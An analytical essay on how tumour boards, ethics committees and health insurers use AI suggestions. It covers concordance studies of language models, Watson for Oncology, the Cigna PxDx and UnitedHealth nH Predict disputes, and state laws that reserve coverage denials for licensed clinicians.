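Most experiments on overruling AI suggestions involve one expert at a time. Tumour boards can better show how a panel responds, because they meet regularly, record their decisions and work from files that a language model can read. But most researchers compare an AI's suggestions with decisions a board made months or years earlier, so the board never sees the suggestions.

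### Watson for Oncology

The best-known early system was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train. Hospital staff entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted possible treatments into three groups: recommended, for consideration and not recommended.

*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson with the tumour board of a cancer centre in Bengaluru, India. It reported 93 per cent concordance on 638 cases, but its method made a high figure more likely. A case counted as a match if the board's choice was in either of Watson's first two groups, even if Watson ranked other treatments higher. The board also reviewed every case where the two had disagreed, without seeing Watson's answer, because treatments had changed since its original decision. It did not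 review the cases where they had agreed, so the review could only add matches. Several of the paper's authors worked for IBM.

In a South Korean study of 65 patients with stomach cancer, the agreement between clinicians and Watson depended heavily on what counted as a match. Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology among Patients with Advanced Gastric Cancer*, found that the clinicians' choice was in Watson's recommended group for 41.5 per cent of patients. Agreement rose to 87.7 per cent when they also counted treatments that Watson listed for consideration. Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, note that two studies of Watson in bowel cancer used the same broader definition.

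Somashekhar's team later reported on 1,000 cases in which the Bengaluru board decided first and then saw Watson's options. The board changed 13.6 per cent of its decisions, most often because Watson had presented newer evidence. When the Korean clinicians disagreed with Watson, they often had local reasons to keep their own choice. Korean health insurance did not cover some of the treatments Watson recommended, and the clinicians commonly used S-1, a chemotherapy drug that is standard in East Asia but not in the United States.

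Differences like these help explain why hospitals lost interest. *IBM pitched its Watson supercomputer as a revolution in cancer care* (Ross and Swetlitz, 2017), an investigation for the health news site STAT, reported that doctors abroad found the advice too American. One Danish hospital dropped Watson after its doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases. Where agreement was high, specialists had little reason to pay for advice they would have given themselves. IBM had run no clinical trial to show that Watson helped patients. In 2018, STAT published details of internal IBM documents that described unsafe recommendations and training on a small number of invented cases. IBM agreed to sell much of its health business in 2022.

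### A board that saw the suggestions

In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026), Buhr, Müller and colleagues put suggestions from two language models before a working tumour board at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany. Seventeen patients took part. The models, Google's gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, are small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so patients' data never left the hospital. The researchers told both models to follow German guidelines but did not give them the text of those guidelines.

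Before each meeting, the researchers gave the models the information from the patient's registration form, including scan and pathology reports, earlier treatment and the question for the board. The board, usually 11 specialists, then discussed the patient as normal, without knowing whether the models had assessed that case. After deciding, it saw both suggestions and could revise its recommendation. An ethics committee required this order so that the models would not influence the board's initial decision.

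The board changed its recommendation for one patient (6 per cent). A scan had shown something unrelated to the main tumour, and nobody had followed it up. Gemma flagged this, and the board added a follow-up examination. Buhr and colleagues don't report what the examination found, so the study doesn't show whether the patient benefited.

With only 17 patients, the true rate of changed recommendations could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 29 per cent. Even if the models changed one recommendation in five, about 12 per cent of studies this size would show at most one change.

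The 6 per cent rate also depends on the ethics committee's rule that the board could change its decision only if a model's suggestion revealed something the board had overlooked or misjudged. The board could not switch to a model's plan merely because it seemed just as good. The rate therefore measures how often the suggestions revealed such a mistake. It can't show how far a board would move towards an AI's suggestions if it were free to adopt them, or if it saw them before deciding.

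Board members also rated the suggestions individually and anonymously. They thought gemma's suggestions could improve the board's decision in 30 per cent of ratings, and gpt-oss's in 23 per cent. But they judged that gemma's advice contained something potentially dangerous in 27 per cent of ratings, and gpt-oss's in 17 per cent. The models made some basic errors. They mistook an operation to collect a tissue sample for an attempt to remove the tumour, and sometimes ignored earlier radiotherapy recorded in the file. One invented a disease called "pulmocarcinoma".

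Reading this advice takes attention away from the patient's file. The researchers had asked for no more than 100 words, but Gemma typically wrote 256, compared with 20 in the board's own recommendation. Gemma's one useful contribution was spotting missing tests, which did not require a treatment plan. A model that only checked the file for missing tests could run when a doctor registers the patient, early enough for the hospital to do the tests before the meeting.

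The study also measured how often the models agreed with the board on whether treatment should aim to cure the patient or only to relieve symptoms and prolong life. Gemma matched the board in 16 of 17 cases (94 per cent) and gpt-oss in ten (59 per cent). Gemma's score is less impressive than it looks, because the board aimed for a cure in 15 of the cases. A model that always answered "cure" would have matched the board in those 15 (88 per cent), one fewer than gemma.

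Gpt-oss gave no clear recommendation for the other seven patients and suggested more examinations instead. It recommended treatment aimed at a cure in all ten cases where it did give a clear recommendation, and the board agreed every time. The two patients whom the board thought incurable must therefore have been among the seven, so the ten matches provide no evidence that gpt-oss can distinguish curable from incurable patients.

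The models did worse on the treatment itself. Gemma put the board's first-line therapy first in six cases (35 per cent) and mentioned it somewhere in ten. Gpt-oss put it first in seven (41 per cent). A suggestion can share the board's aim and still recommend a different treatment, so a concordance figure means little unless the reader knows what the researchers compared.

### Agreement by cancer and model

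Other researchers in 2026 gave a language model the information a board had received in past cases and compared its answer with the board's recorded decision. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on cancers of the bile ducts and pancreas at a South Korean hospital. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) studied patients in Aachen, Germany, half with bile duct cancer and half with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver.

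Farzaliyeva and colleagues used bowel cancer cases in Ankara to compare two Google models, the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 and MedGemma, which was trained on medical data. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) covered patients with this skin cancer in Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina.

| Study | Patients | Agreement with the board | Board's most common decision |
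|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 107, bile duct or pancreatic cancer | GPT-4o 72.9%, GPT-5.2 68.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 67.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48.6% | Chemotherapy, 72% |
| Palzer and colleagues | 50, bile duct cancer | ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 56% | Surgery, 56% |
| Palzer and colleagues | 50, hepatocellular carcinoma | ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) 66%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 38% | Surgery or drug treatment, 20% each |
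| Farzaliyeva and colleagues | 300, bowel cancer | Gemini 2.5 85%, MedGemma 70–74% | Chemotherapy before or after surgery, 42% |
| Babic and colleagues | 151, melanoma | Favourable ratings: ChatGPT-4o 94.4%, ChatGPT-5 Thinking 93.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 79.3% | Surgery alone, 68% |

The studies measured agreement differently, so their results don't show that AI is better at melanoma than at liver cancer. In the melanoma study, four oncologists used a scale from 1 to 4 to rate how closely each suggestion agreed with the board's decision, and the table gives the share of ratings that were 3 or 4. A suggestion could earn a 3 without matching the board exactly. In the other studies, researchers sorted treatments into categories and counted exact matches, which are harder to achieve when there are more categories. Jo and colleagues had five categories, and the board in Aachen used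 nine for hepatocellular carcinoma.

The comparison between Gemini and MedGemma was also uneven. Farzaliyeva and colleagues gave Gemini an American cancer guideline to read with every case but gave MedGemma none, because their computers could not handle that much text. Gemini's lead might have come from the guideline, the model or both.

In Aachen, Claude scored low mainly because it asked for more tests in 22 of the 50 bile duct cases, while the board did so in three. It is hard to judge from the figures whether this was too cautious. In 19 of the 50 cases, nobody had confirmed the cancer from a tissue sample, so some requests may have been reasonable. But the board's specialists could see the scans themselves and may have been sure enough to proceed, and waiting for tests can give a tumour time to grow. Concordance counts every such request as a mismatch with the board, even if the request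 was reasonable.

### What one answer for everyone would score

Agreement can be high simply because one treatment is common. In the study by Jo and colleagues, the board chose chemotherapy in 77 of 107 cases, surgery in 25, active surveillance in two, further evaluation in two and radiotherapy in one. Recommending chemotherapy for every patient would have matched the board's choice in 72.0 per cent of cases.

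Jo and colleagues describe the models' overall agreement with the board as generally between 60 and 70 per cent, but agreement on the models' first answers ranged from 48.6 to 72.9 per cent. The best model, GPT-4o, matched the board in 78 cases, one more than recommending chemotherapy for every patient would have matched. The other three models did worse than that blanket recommendation.

The researchers asked each model about every case four times, so they could also use its most frequent answer. Gemini did best on this measure, matching the board in 76 of 102 cases (74.5 per cent), after the researchers left out five cases with no single most frequent answer. Recommending chemotherapy to everyone would have matched the board in between 70.6 and 75.5 per cent of these 102 cases, depending on how many of the five excluded cases were chemotherapy cases. Gemini may therefore have done slightly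 better or slightly worse than recommending chemotherapy to everyone.

The researchers classified each plan by its first treatment, so chemotherapy to shrink a tumour before surgery counted as chemotherapy, which made chemotherapy more common in their data. If a model suggested this and the board wanted to operate at once, they recorded a disagreement, even though both plans included removing the tumour. They also counted two plans that began with chemotherapy as a match, even if only one of them led to an operation.

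None of this makes the models worthless. Chemotherapy for everyone would miss all 25 patients whom the board chose for surgery, and the models found some of them. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* gives credit for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often the board and the model chose each treatment. GPT-4o's observed agreement was 0.729, and its published kappa of 0.434 implies an expected agreement of about 0.52, so it achieved about 43% of the possible improvement over chance. Recommending chemotherapy to everyone would have a kappa of zero, because its observed and expected agreement would both be 0.72. Claude's first answers had a kappa of only 0.115.

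Researchers can also score each treatment separately. For surgery, the F1 score combines the share of the board's surgical patients that a model identifies with the share of the model's surgical suggestions that match the board's decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The four models scored between 0.40 and 0.52 for surgery and between 0.62 and 0.84 for chemotherapy, but suggesting chemotherapy for every patient would also score 0.84. The models were therefore weakest on the decision to operate, where a wrong answer could deprive a patient of the chance of a cure.

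The bowel cancer study was a harder test, since always choosing the most common decision would have matched the board only 42 per cent of the time. Gemini matched it 85 per cent of the time. But it did poorly on the nine patients the board sent for surgery or a similar procedure, recommending palliative chemotherapy, which does not aim to cure, for six of them. MedGemma, at its more predictable setting, recommended chemotherapy for 49 of the 84 patients the board wanted only to monitor. A board aware of these patterns could check Gemini's advice most carefully when surgery was possible, and MedGemma's when the patient might need no treatment.

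### When the board may be wrong

Measuring concordance means taking the board's decision as the right answer. Suppose there are two possible treatments for each patient, and the board chooses the better one in 80 cases out of 100. A model that was always right would match the board in only 80 cases, while one that made the same mistakes as the board, and no others, would match it in all 100. A model that was also right in 80 cases, but whose mistakes were independent of the board's, would match it in 68 cases, 64 where both were right and four where both were wrong.

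In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's recommendations with treatment guidelines as well as a tumour board's recommendations. The 30 patients, in Brandenburg, Germany, had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer and needed a plan for what to do next. A surgical oncologist worked out what the German guidelines recommended for each patient. The researchers gave ChatGPT the guidelines, ran every case three times and used the majority answer. ChatGPT and the tumour board each fully matched the guidelines in 21 cases.

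The board and ChatGPT each followed the guidelines for 21 of the 30 patients, but not for all the same ones. Both followed them for 17 patients, only the board did for four, only ChatGPT did for another four, and neither did for five. If the researchers had compared ChatGPT only with the board, they would have counted the four cases where it alone followed the guidelines as its mistakes.

In five cases, ChatGPT departed from the guidelines in a major way, such as by leaving out a whole type of treatment. The board had also departed from them in four of those cases. Krollmann and colleagues take this as a sign that both struggled with the same difficult cases, not that ChatGPT had simply failed.

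Guidelines aren't a perfect standard either, because expert panels write them for typical patients. A board may have good reason to depart from them when a patient is frail or doesn't want more treatment. The standard in this study also depended on one specialist's reading of the guidelines. All of the comparisons are between one group of experts' judgments and another's, and together they cover 30 patients.

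The board in Aachen made its decisions in 2022 and 2023, but the models date from 2026, and their training data may include treatments introduced since then. The researchers told the models to use only information available at the time of the decisions, but such an instruction can't reliably exclude later information. Any suggestion that differed from the board's because treatment had changed since would have lowered concordance.

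Farzaliyeva and colleagues also asked how much harm a disagreement could do. Two senior members of the board judged the safety of each suggestion without knowing which model had written it. They rated 32 of Gemini's 300 suggestions discordant with the board's decision but only seven harmful. They rated 37 of MedGemma's suggestions harmful at one setting and 44 at another. These figures are more useful than concordance to a hospital choosing between systems. However, both judges belonged to the board whose decisions served as the standard, so they may have been inclined to see departures from those decisions as risky.

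### Asking the same question again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different advice about the same patient. When Jo and colleagues repeated their questions in new sessions, Gemini gave a different answer 12.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 30.2 per cent. In Brandenburg, ChatGPT gave the same recommendation in all three runs in 68 per cent of comparisons across three sets of guidelines.

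A board that receives one suggestion can't see this variation. A second run might produce a different recommendation with an equally confident explanation. Jo and colleagues found that the models' reasons were fluent whether or not the recommendation agreed with the board's, so a fluent explanation doesn't show that the answer is stable. A hospital could run each case several times and show the board every result. If three runs recommended surgery and two recommended chemotherapy, the members would know that the recommendation was unstable.

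Repeating a question can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, and it may not help with the hardest patients. In 17 of the 107 Korean cases, all four models' first answers differed from the board's. None of these 17 patients was among the 31 whose tumours surgeons could not remove, who had fewer options. The 17 cases were more likely to involve pancreatic cancer, a cancer that had returned or was already under treatment, or a decision on which the board's own members had little agreement. The link with low agreement is based on only seven cases. If larger studies confirm it, the models would differ from boards most often in the cases where a second opinion would be most useful to the board, but where a mismatch is the weakest evidence of who is right.

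### What happened to the patients

None of these studies tested whether patients do better when a tumour board sees an AI's suggestions. Palzer and colleagues came closest by following a few patients for whom the board and ChatGPT had disagreed. The board recommended surgery for four patients with bile duct cancer, and ChatGPT did not. Surgeons completely removed the tumour in two patients, who were both still alive when the researchers wrote their paper. In the other two, the surgeons found they could not remove it. One of these patients had serious complications, and both later died.

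If the board had followed ChatGPT, the first two patients might have lost their chance of a cure, and the other two might have avoided a useless operation. Four patients are too few to show which approach is better, especially since nobody knows how long any of them would have lived with the alternative.

Comparing more patients in this way would not solve the problem. Suppose an AI recommends standard treatment to nearly everyone, and a board agrees except when patients are too weak for it. Patients whose treatment matched the AI's advice would live longer because they were healthier to begin with. To find out whether the advice helps, researchers would need to randomly choose which cases the board sees with an AI suggestion, then follow all the patients. Buhr and colleagues calculate that even a study comparing how likely two models were to improve the board's recommendation would need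 240 patients. A trial of survival would probably need many more, since most suggestions change nothing.

Transplants raise a further difficulty, because an organ given to one patient is not available to another. The Aachen board recommended a transplant, or treatment to control the tumour while waiting for one, for 13 of the 50 patients with hepatocellular carcinoma. ChatGPT's recommendation matched the board's for nine of those 13. Claude suggested treating 14 patients while they waited for a transplant, compared with the board's seven.

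A separate selection committee usually decides who joins the transplant waiting list. It has to compare patients, while the models in Aachen advised on one patient at a time. If an AI recommended transplants too freely, the tumour board might send the committee more candidates for the same number of organs. None of the tumour-board studies tested how a selection committee would respond.

### Models and doctors on patient autonomy

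Concordance is even harder to interpret in ethics cases, because there may be no later scan or survival figure to show who was right. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Mayo Clinic in the United States, used the majority view of five doctors in emergency medicine, surgery and radiology as the standard. The doctors and three language models answered yes-or-no questions about 44 invented cases involving patients' autonomy. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain is in distress but knows where he is, and he refuses help from an ambulance crew. The question is whether the crew should take him to hospital anyway.

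At first, ChatGPT matched the doctors' majority in 27 cases, Llama in 26 and Gemini in 22. Gemini's kappa was zero, meaning it agreed with the doctors no more than chance would predict. The researchers then revised their instructions to the models, for example by rewording questions, adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning, until they could not reduce the disagreements any further. Agreement rose to 39 cases for ChatGPT, 40 for Llama and 38 for Gemini.

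The improvement is hard to interpret because the researchers do not describe testing the final instructions on new cases. The wording may suit these 44 cases but help little with other cases. The ethics program METHAD, for example, did worse on cases it had not trained on.

In one of their examples, rewording the question supplied part of the ethical analysis. A nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school, and a teacher takes her to hospital. She needs an operation, but not urgently. The researchers asked Gemini whether the surgeon could proceed, and its answer was yes, because surgery was in her best interest. They then had ChatGPT refine the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". Gemini's answer changed to no, because her parents had not agreed. The hard part of this case is noticing that consent is missing. The new question points to that, so an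 ethics committee that can write it has already identified the problem.

Before the researchers changed anything, the doctors agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.77), as did the models (0.73), but the two groups agreed poorly with each other. A hospital that consulted all three models might have taken their agreement as a sign that they were right, when they shared a tendency that the doctors did not. The doctors may also have had a shared tendency, since none of them took part as an ethicist or a patient.

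### A committee that consults one model

Newer models disagree with one another often enough for the choice of model to matter. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short dilemmas about clinical practice, technology, research and public health. They asked each of five models three times whether to approve the action proposed in each dilemma. They set no correct answers, so the study measures how the models differ, not which is best.

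DeepSeek-R1 answered yes 44 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 39 per cent for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only 17 per cent for Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model. On average, any two models gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time. Claude refused to answer one question. Of the 59 questions that all five models answered, they agreed on 32 and split on 27.

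Llama alone disagreed with the other models in 13 of the 27 splits. The other four disagreed among themselves in the remaining 14, or 24 per cent of all cases. The published splits imply that any two of those four would have given different answers in 12 to 14 per cent of cases. A committee using one of them would therefore have received the opposite advice in roughly one case in eight if the hospital had bought another of the four.

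The committee would have no easy way of telling which cases these were. Asking the same model again would seldom help, because the models were much more consistent with themselves than with each other. Claude gave the same answer all three times in every case it answered, and GPT-5 did so in 95 per cent of cases. The models disagreed about as often in cases the researchers had labelled easy (nine of 17) as in those they had labelled hard (four of eight). The models' stated confidence is not a safe guide either, since without correct answers nobody could check whether a more confident model was right more often.

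The dilemmas were also much simpler than real referrals. Half of them described the situation in 18 words or fewer, and no trained ethicist helped write them. A real file contains family history, conflicting accounts and earlier decisions, any of which could lead two models to different conclusions or help them reach the same one. The rate of disagreement in an actual committee might therefore be higher or lower.

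A committee could consult two models from different companies and look closely at any case where they differ. In the dialysis case, one might suggest continuing treatment while a psychiatrist sees the patient, and the other might suggest respecting her refusal now. The committee would then know that more than one suggestion was reasonable, and could ask which facts or values led to the difference. It should not simply count how many models make each suggestion. Four models might agree because they were trained on similar texts, and in the Mayo Clinic study three models agreed with one another but differed from the doctors.

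Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' explanations in seven of the cases where all five had answered no, and the main justifications differed materially in two. If one model's reason for not stopping the patient's dialysis was that she might lack capacity, and another's was that her life was still worth prolonging, the committee would learn very little from their agreement. An assessment could answer the first concern within days, but a patient with capacity is entitled to judge for herself whether her life is worth prolonging.

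## Health insurers and the laws that reserve decisions for people

Ethics committees and tumour boards mostly advise, but a health insurer's doctor can refuse payment for a treatment. The patient then has to find the money, appeal or go without. American insurers employ these doctors for *utilisation review*, checking whether a treatment is medically necessary. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Disputes over two large insurers concern what the doctors did before signing refusals, and whether software had in effect already determined the outcome.

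### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system at the insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. When a claim didn't match the list, software marked it for refusal and a company doctor signed the refusal. Former Cigna doctors said they signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Software can check claims against a list without machine learning, so a company can make a doctor's authority over claims a formality without using advanced AI.

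According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The case against the system doesn't depend on that average. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months, so even if she had worked 320 hours and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

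Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine claims, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is refused care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The evidence comes from reporters, documents and former staff, not from a court. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, defended it while confirming that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims.

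Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these refusals after a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. People normally discover a deficiency through a test, so this reason made little sense. An outside reviewer read his records and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal.

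The system also changed which claims were worth refusing. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, involving a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small claims. In 2014, the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce over 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If reading each file had cost more than that, the refusals would have lost money. A law that requires real review can therefore prevent some refusals by making them too expensive. Muney sees this as a drawback because more reviewing adds administrative cost, and he believes everyone gains when insurers avoid paying for unneeded care.

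ProPublica later reported that a US House committee had asked Cigna for documents about PxDx. The Hospitalist reported that two plan members had sued Cigna in California, accusing it of failing to review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively, as state rules require. Cigna was still fighting a case over PxDx in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

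### nH Predict and the timing of a review

The second dispute involves Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many members get their benefits through private plans, known as Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, which sells such plans, owns naviHealth, a company that reviews care after a hospital stay. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of past patients and estimates how long she will need to be in a nursing facility.

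Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered recounts that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, claiming that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an earlier STAT investigation, which reported that managers set a goal for staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. If the goal applied to averages, one patient could stay longer only if another left early.

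UnitedHealth gives a very different account. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth business, said in Becker's' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the tool guides families and carers and does not make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the procedure in more detail:

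1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient's stay and collects records from the facility.
2. On dates that the coordinator sets, sometimes with help from nH Predict, she reviews whether the patient still needs the care.
3. She may approve more days. If she can't tell whether the care is necessary, she must refer the case to a doctor.
4. The doctor reviews the individual patient's records against Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict, and alone can refuse.

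NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these doctors, who train for eight to twelve weeks when they join. If this account is accurate, the doctors have much more authority in practice than Cigna's reportedly had.

The software can still have a good deal of influence. Suppose nH Predict estimates 17 days for one patient and 25 for another with the same needs. The coordinator might review the first patient on day 16 and the second on day 24. A doctor could then judge both cases carefully and refuse further cover to each, but the second patient would have had eight more days. The software would have influenced the timing of the reviews, though the doctor made the decisions. This is lawful if the doctor applies the right criteria, but a doctor's independent judgement on the final decision doesn't prove that the software had no effect.

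### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients pursue their claim for breach of contract and a related claim of bad faith. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise.

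In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota widened the search for evidence (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must hand over documents about whether naviHealth designed nH Predict to replace doctors, what savings it expected, how it assessed and rewarded its staff, and what its internal AI review board found. It doesn't have to disclose the source code or the underlying data. The court has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

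The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth started using both in 2019, so the increase can't show whether the software, the contractor's staff or their targets caused it.

In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may change because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a defence and told both sides to propose a new timetable (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The defence relies on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator.

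In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the patients measure their loss by price, arguing that members overpaid for plans that promised human review. On this theory, a member could have lost money even if the software judged her claim correctly, because she had paid for that review. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's plan did not cover his services after the denial, but it denies the main allegations and any liability.

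### What successful appeals can prove

The "90 per cent error rate" that people often quote for nH Predict doesn't measure how often the software was wrong. It comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90 per cent of their appeals but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980 refusals, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

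Official figures give a better picture of insurers' refusals, but not of the software. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers it covered refused 12 per cent of them. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the refusals and won 95 per cent of those appeals. Of every 100 refusals, the insurers therefore reversed about 17, upheld one and never reconsidered 82.

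NaviHealth refused 14 per cent of the requests it handled, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that did the work themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals on appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered treats these reversals as evidence about decisions tied to an algorithm. But UnitedHealth told the court that naviHealth's coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for pre-admission reviews in May 2023, a year before these requests. If so, people made these refusals without the tool. Some appeals may have succeeded because they included new records, but a 97 per cent reversal rate suggests that the first reviews had serious problems that removing the software would not have fixed.

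### California's Senate Bill 1120 and later state laws

California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It forbids an insurer's software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

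California had already reserved these refusals for competent professionals, so the law mainly adds rules for software. A tool may not rely solely on data about a group of patients or supplant a professional's decision. The insurer must disclose how it uses the tool, review its results regularly and let the state inspect it. A doctor who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds would not have considered each patient's history. The law sets no minimum time for a review, but it does limit how long insurers can take, requiring them to answer urgent requests within 72 hours.

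Other states chose different words for how much the software may contribute:

- Nebraska forbids insurers to use an AI algorithm as the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary.
- Texas forbids an automated system to make such a refusal "wholly or partly", though it may help with administration and detecting fraud.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

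An insurer could try to satisfy Nebraska's rule by adding a doctor who nearly always agrees with the software. The Texas wording is stricter, but it isn't obvious when a suggestion becomes part of a decision. If software highlights three passages in a patient's record and a doctor refuses the claim because of them, a lawyer could argue that the highlighting was part of the decision or that it wasn't. Arizona's law comes closest to describing what the doctor must do, but "independent" is hard to prove, especially if she has read the software's recommendation first.

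None of these laws would have helped Lokken, even if his state had passed them. Federal law largely displaces state regulation of Medicare Advantage, and state insurance laws generally don't reach employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. Medicare has its own rule that a doctor or other suitable professional must review a refusal based on medical necessity. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) told insurers that they could use software to predict the length of a stay but couldn't end care based on the prediction alone. The patients suing UnitedHealth have to rely on their contracts because the court dismissed claims that would have required it to apply Medicare's standards.

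### Software that may approve but not refuse

Most of these rules stop software from refusing care but let it approve requests. California's law is slightly ambiguous, because one sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a professional, but that sentence refers back to a provision about refusals.

There are good reasons to treat approvals and refusals differently. An insurer usually loses some money when software wrongly approves a scan, but a patient who is wrongly refused one may lose her chance of early treatment, and she is less able to absorb the mistake. Automatic approval also saves time for patients whose requests are plainly justified. NaviHealth applies the same restriction to its coordinators, who can approve care but not refuse it.

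*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies the principle to humanitarian aid. The software ranks households for a person to review, and it "may not reject anyone on its own". But when the budget is fixed, helping one household leaves less for the next, so a family at the bottom of the list might receive nothing even though neither the software nor a person rejected it. The rule works best when approving one person doesn't take another's place, so it would offer little protection in allocating transplants. Nowak trained and tested the model mainly on an invented population, so the paper doesn't show how people would review such a list.

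Sorting can affect insurance decisions too. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests deserve approval. Software that can only approve requests or pass them to a doctor approves 810 of those 900 and mistakenly approves 20 of the other 100. The doctor receives the remaining 170, of which 90 deserve approval. If she takes the lack of an automatic approval as a sign that something is wrong and refuses them all, she will be wrong 53 per cent of the time.

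WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) applies this division of work to traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to review advance requests for selected services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's rules. Doctors may skip the advance request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

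This is a considerable change because traditional Medicare has rarely required advance approval. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports fewer than 400,000 such reviews in traditional Medicare in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage.

Critics of WISeR worry most that CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. The clinician who refuses a request therefore works for a company that earns more when it refuses more. CMS can audit the decisions and penalise poor performance, and doctors can resubmit requests. These checks may be enough, but a licence doesn't protect a reviewer from pressure to refuse. To measure that pressure, CMS could send the same requests to clinicians paid a flat fee and compare the decisions.

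### When a score is already the decision

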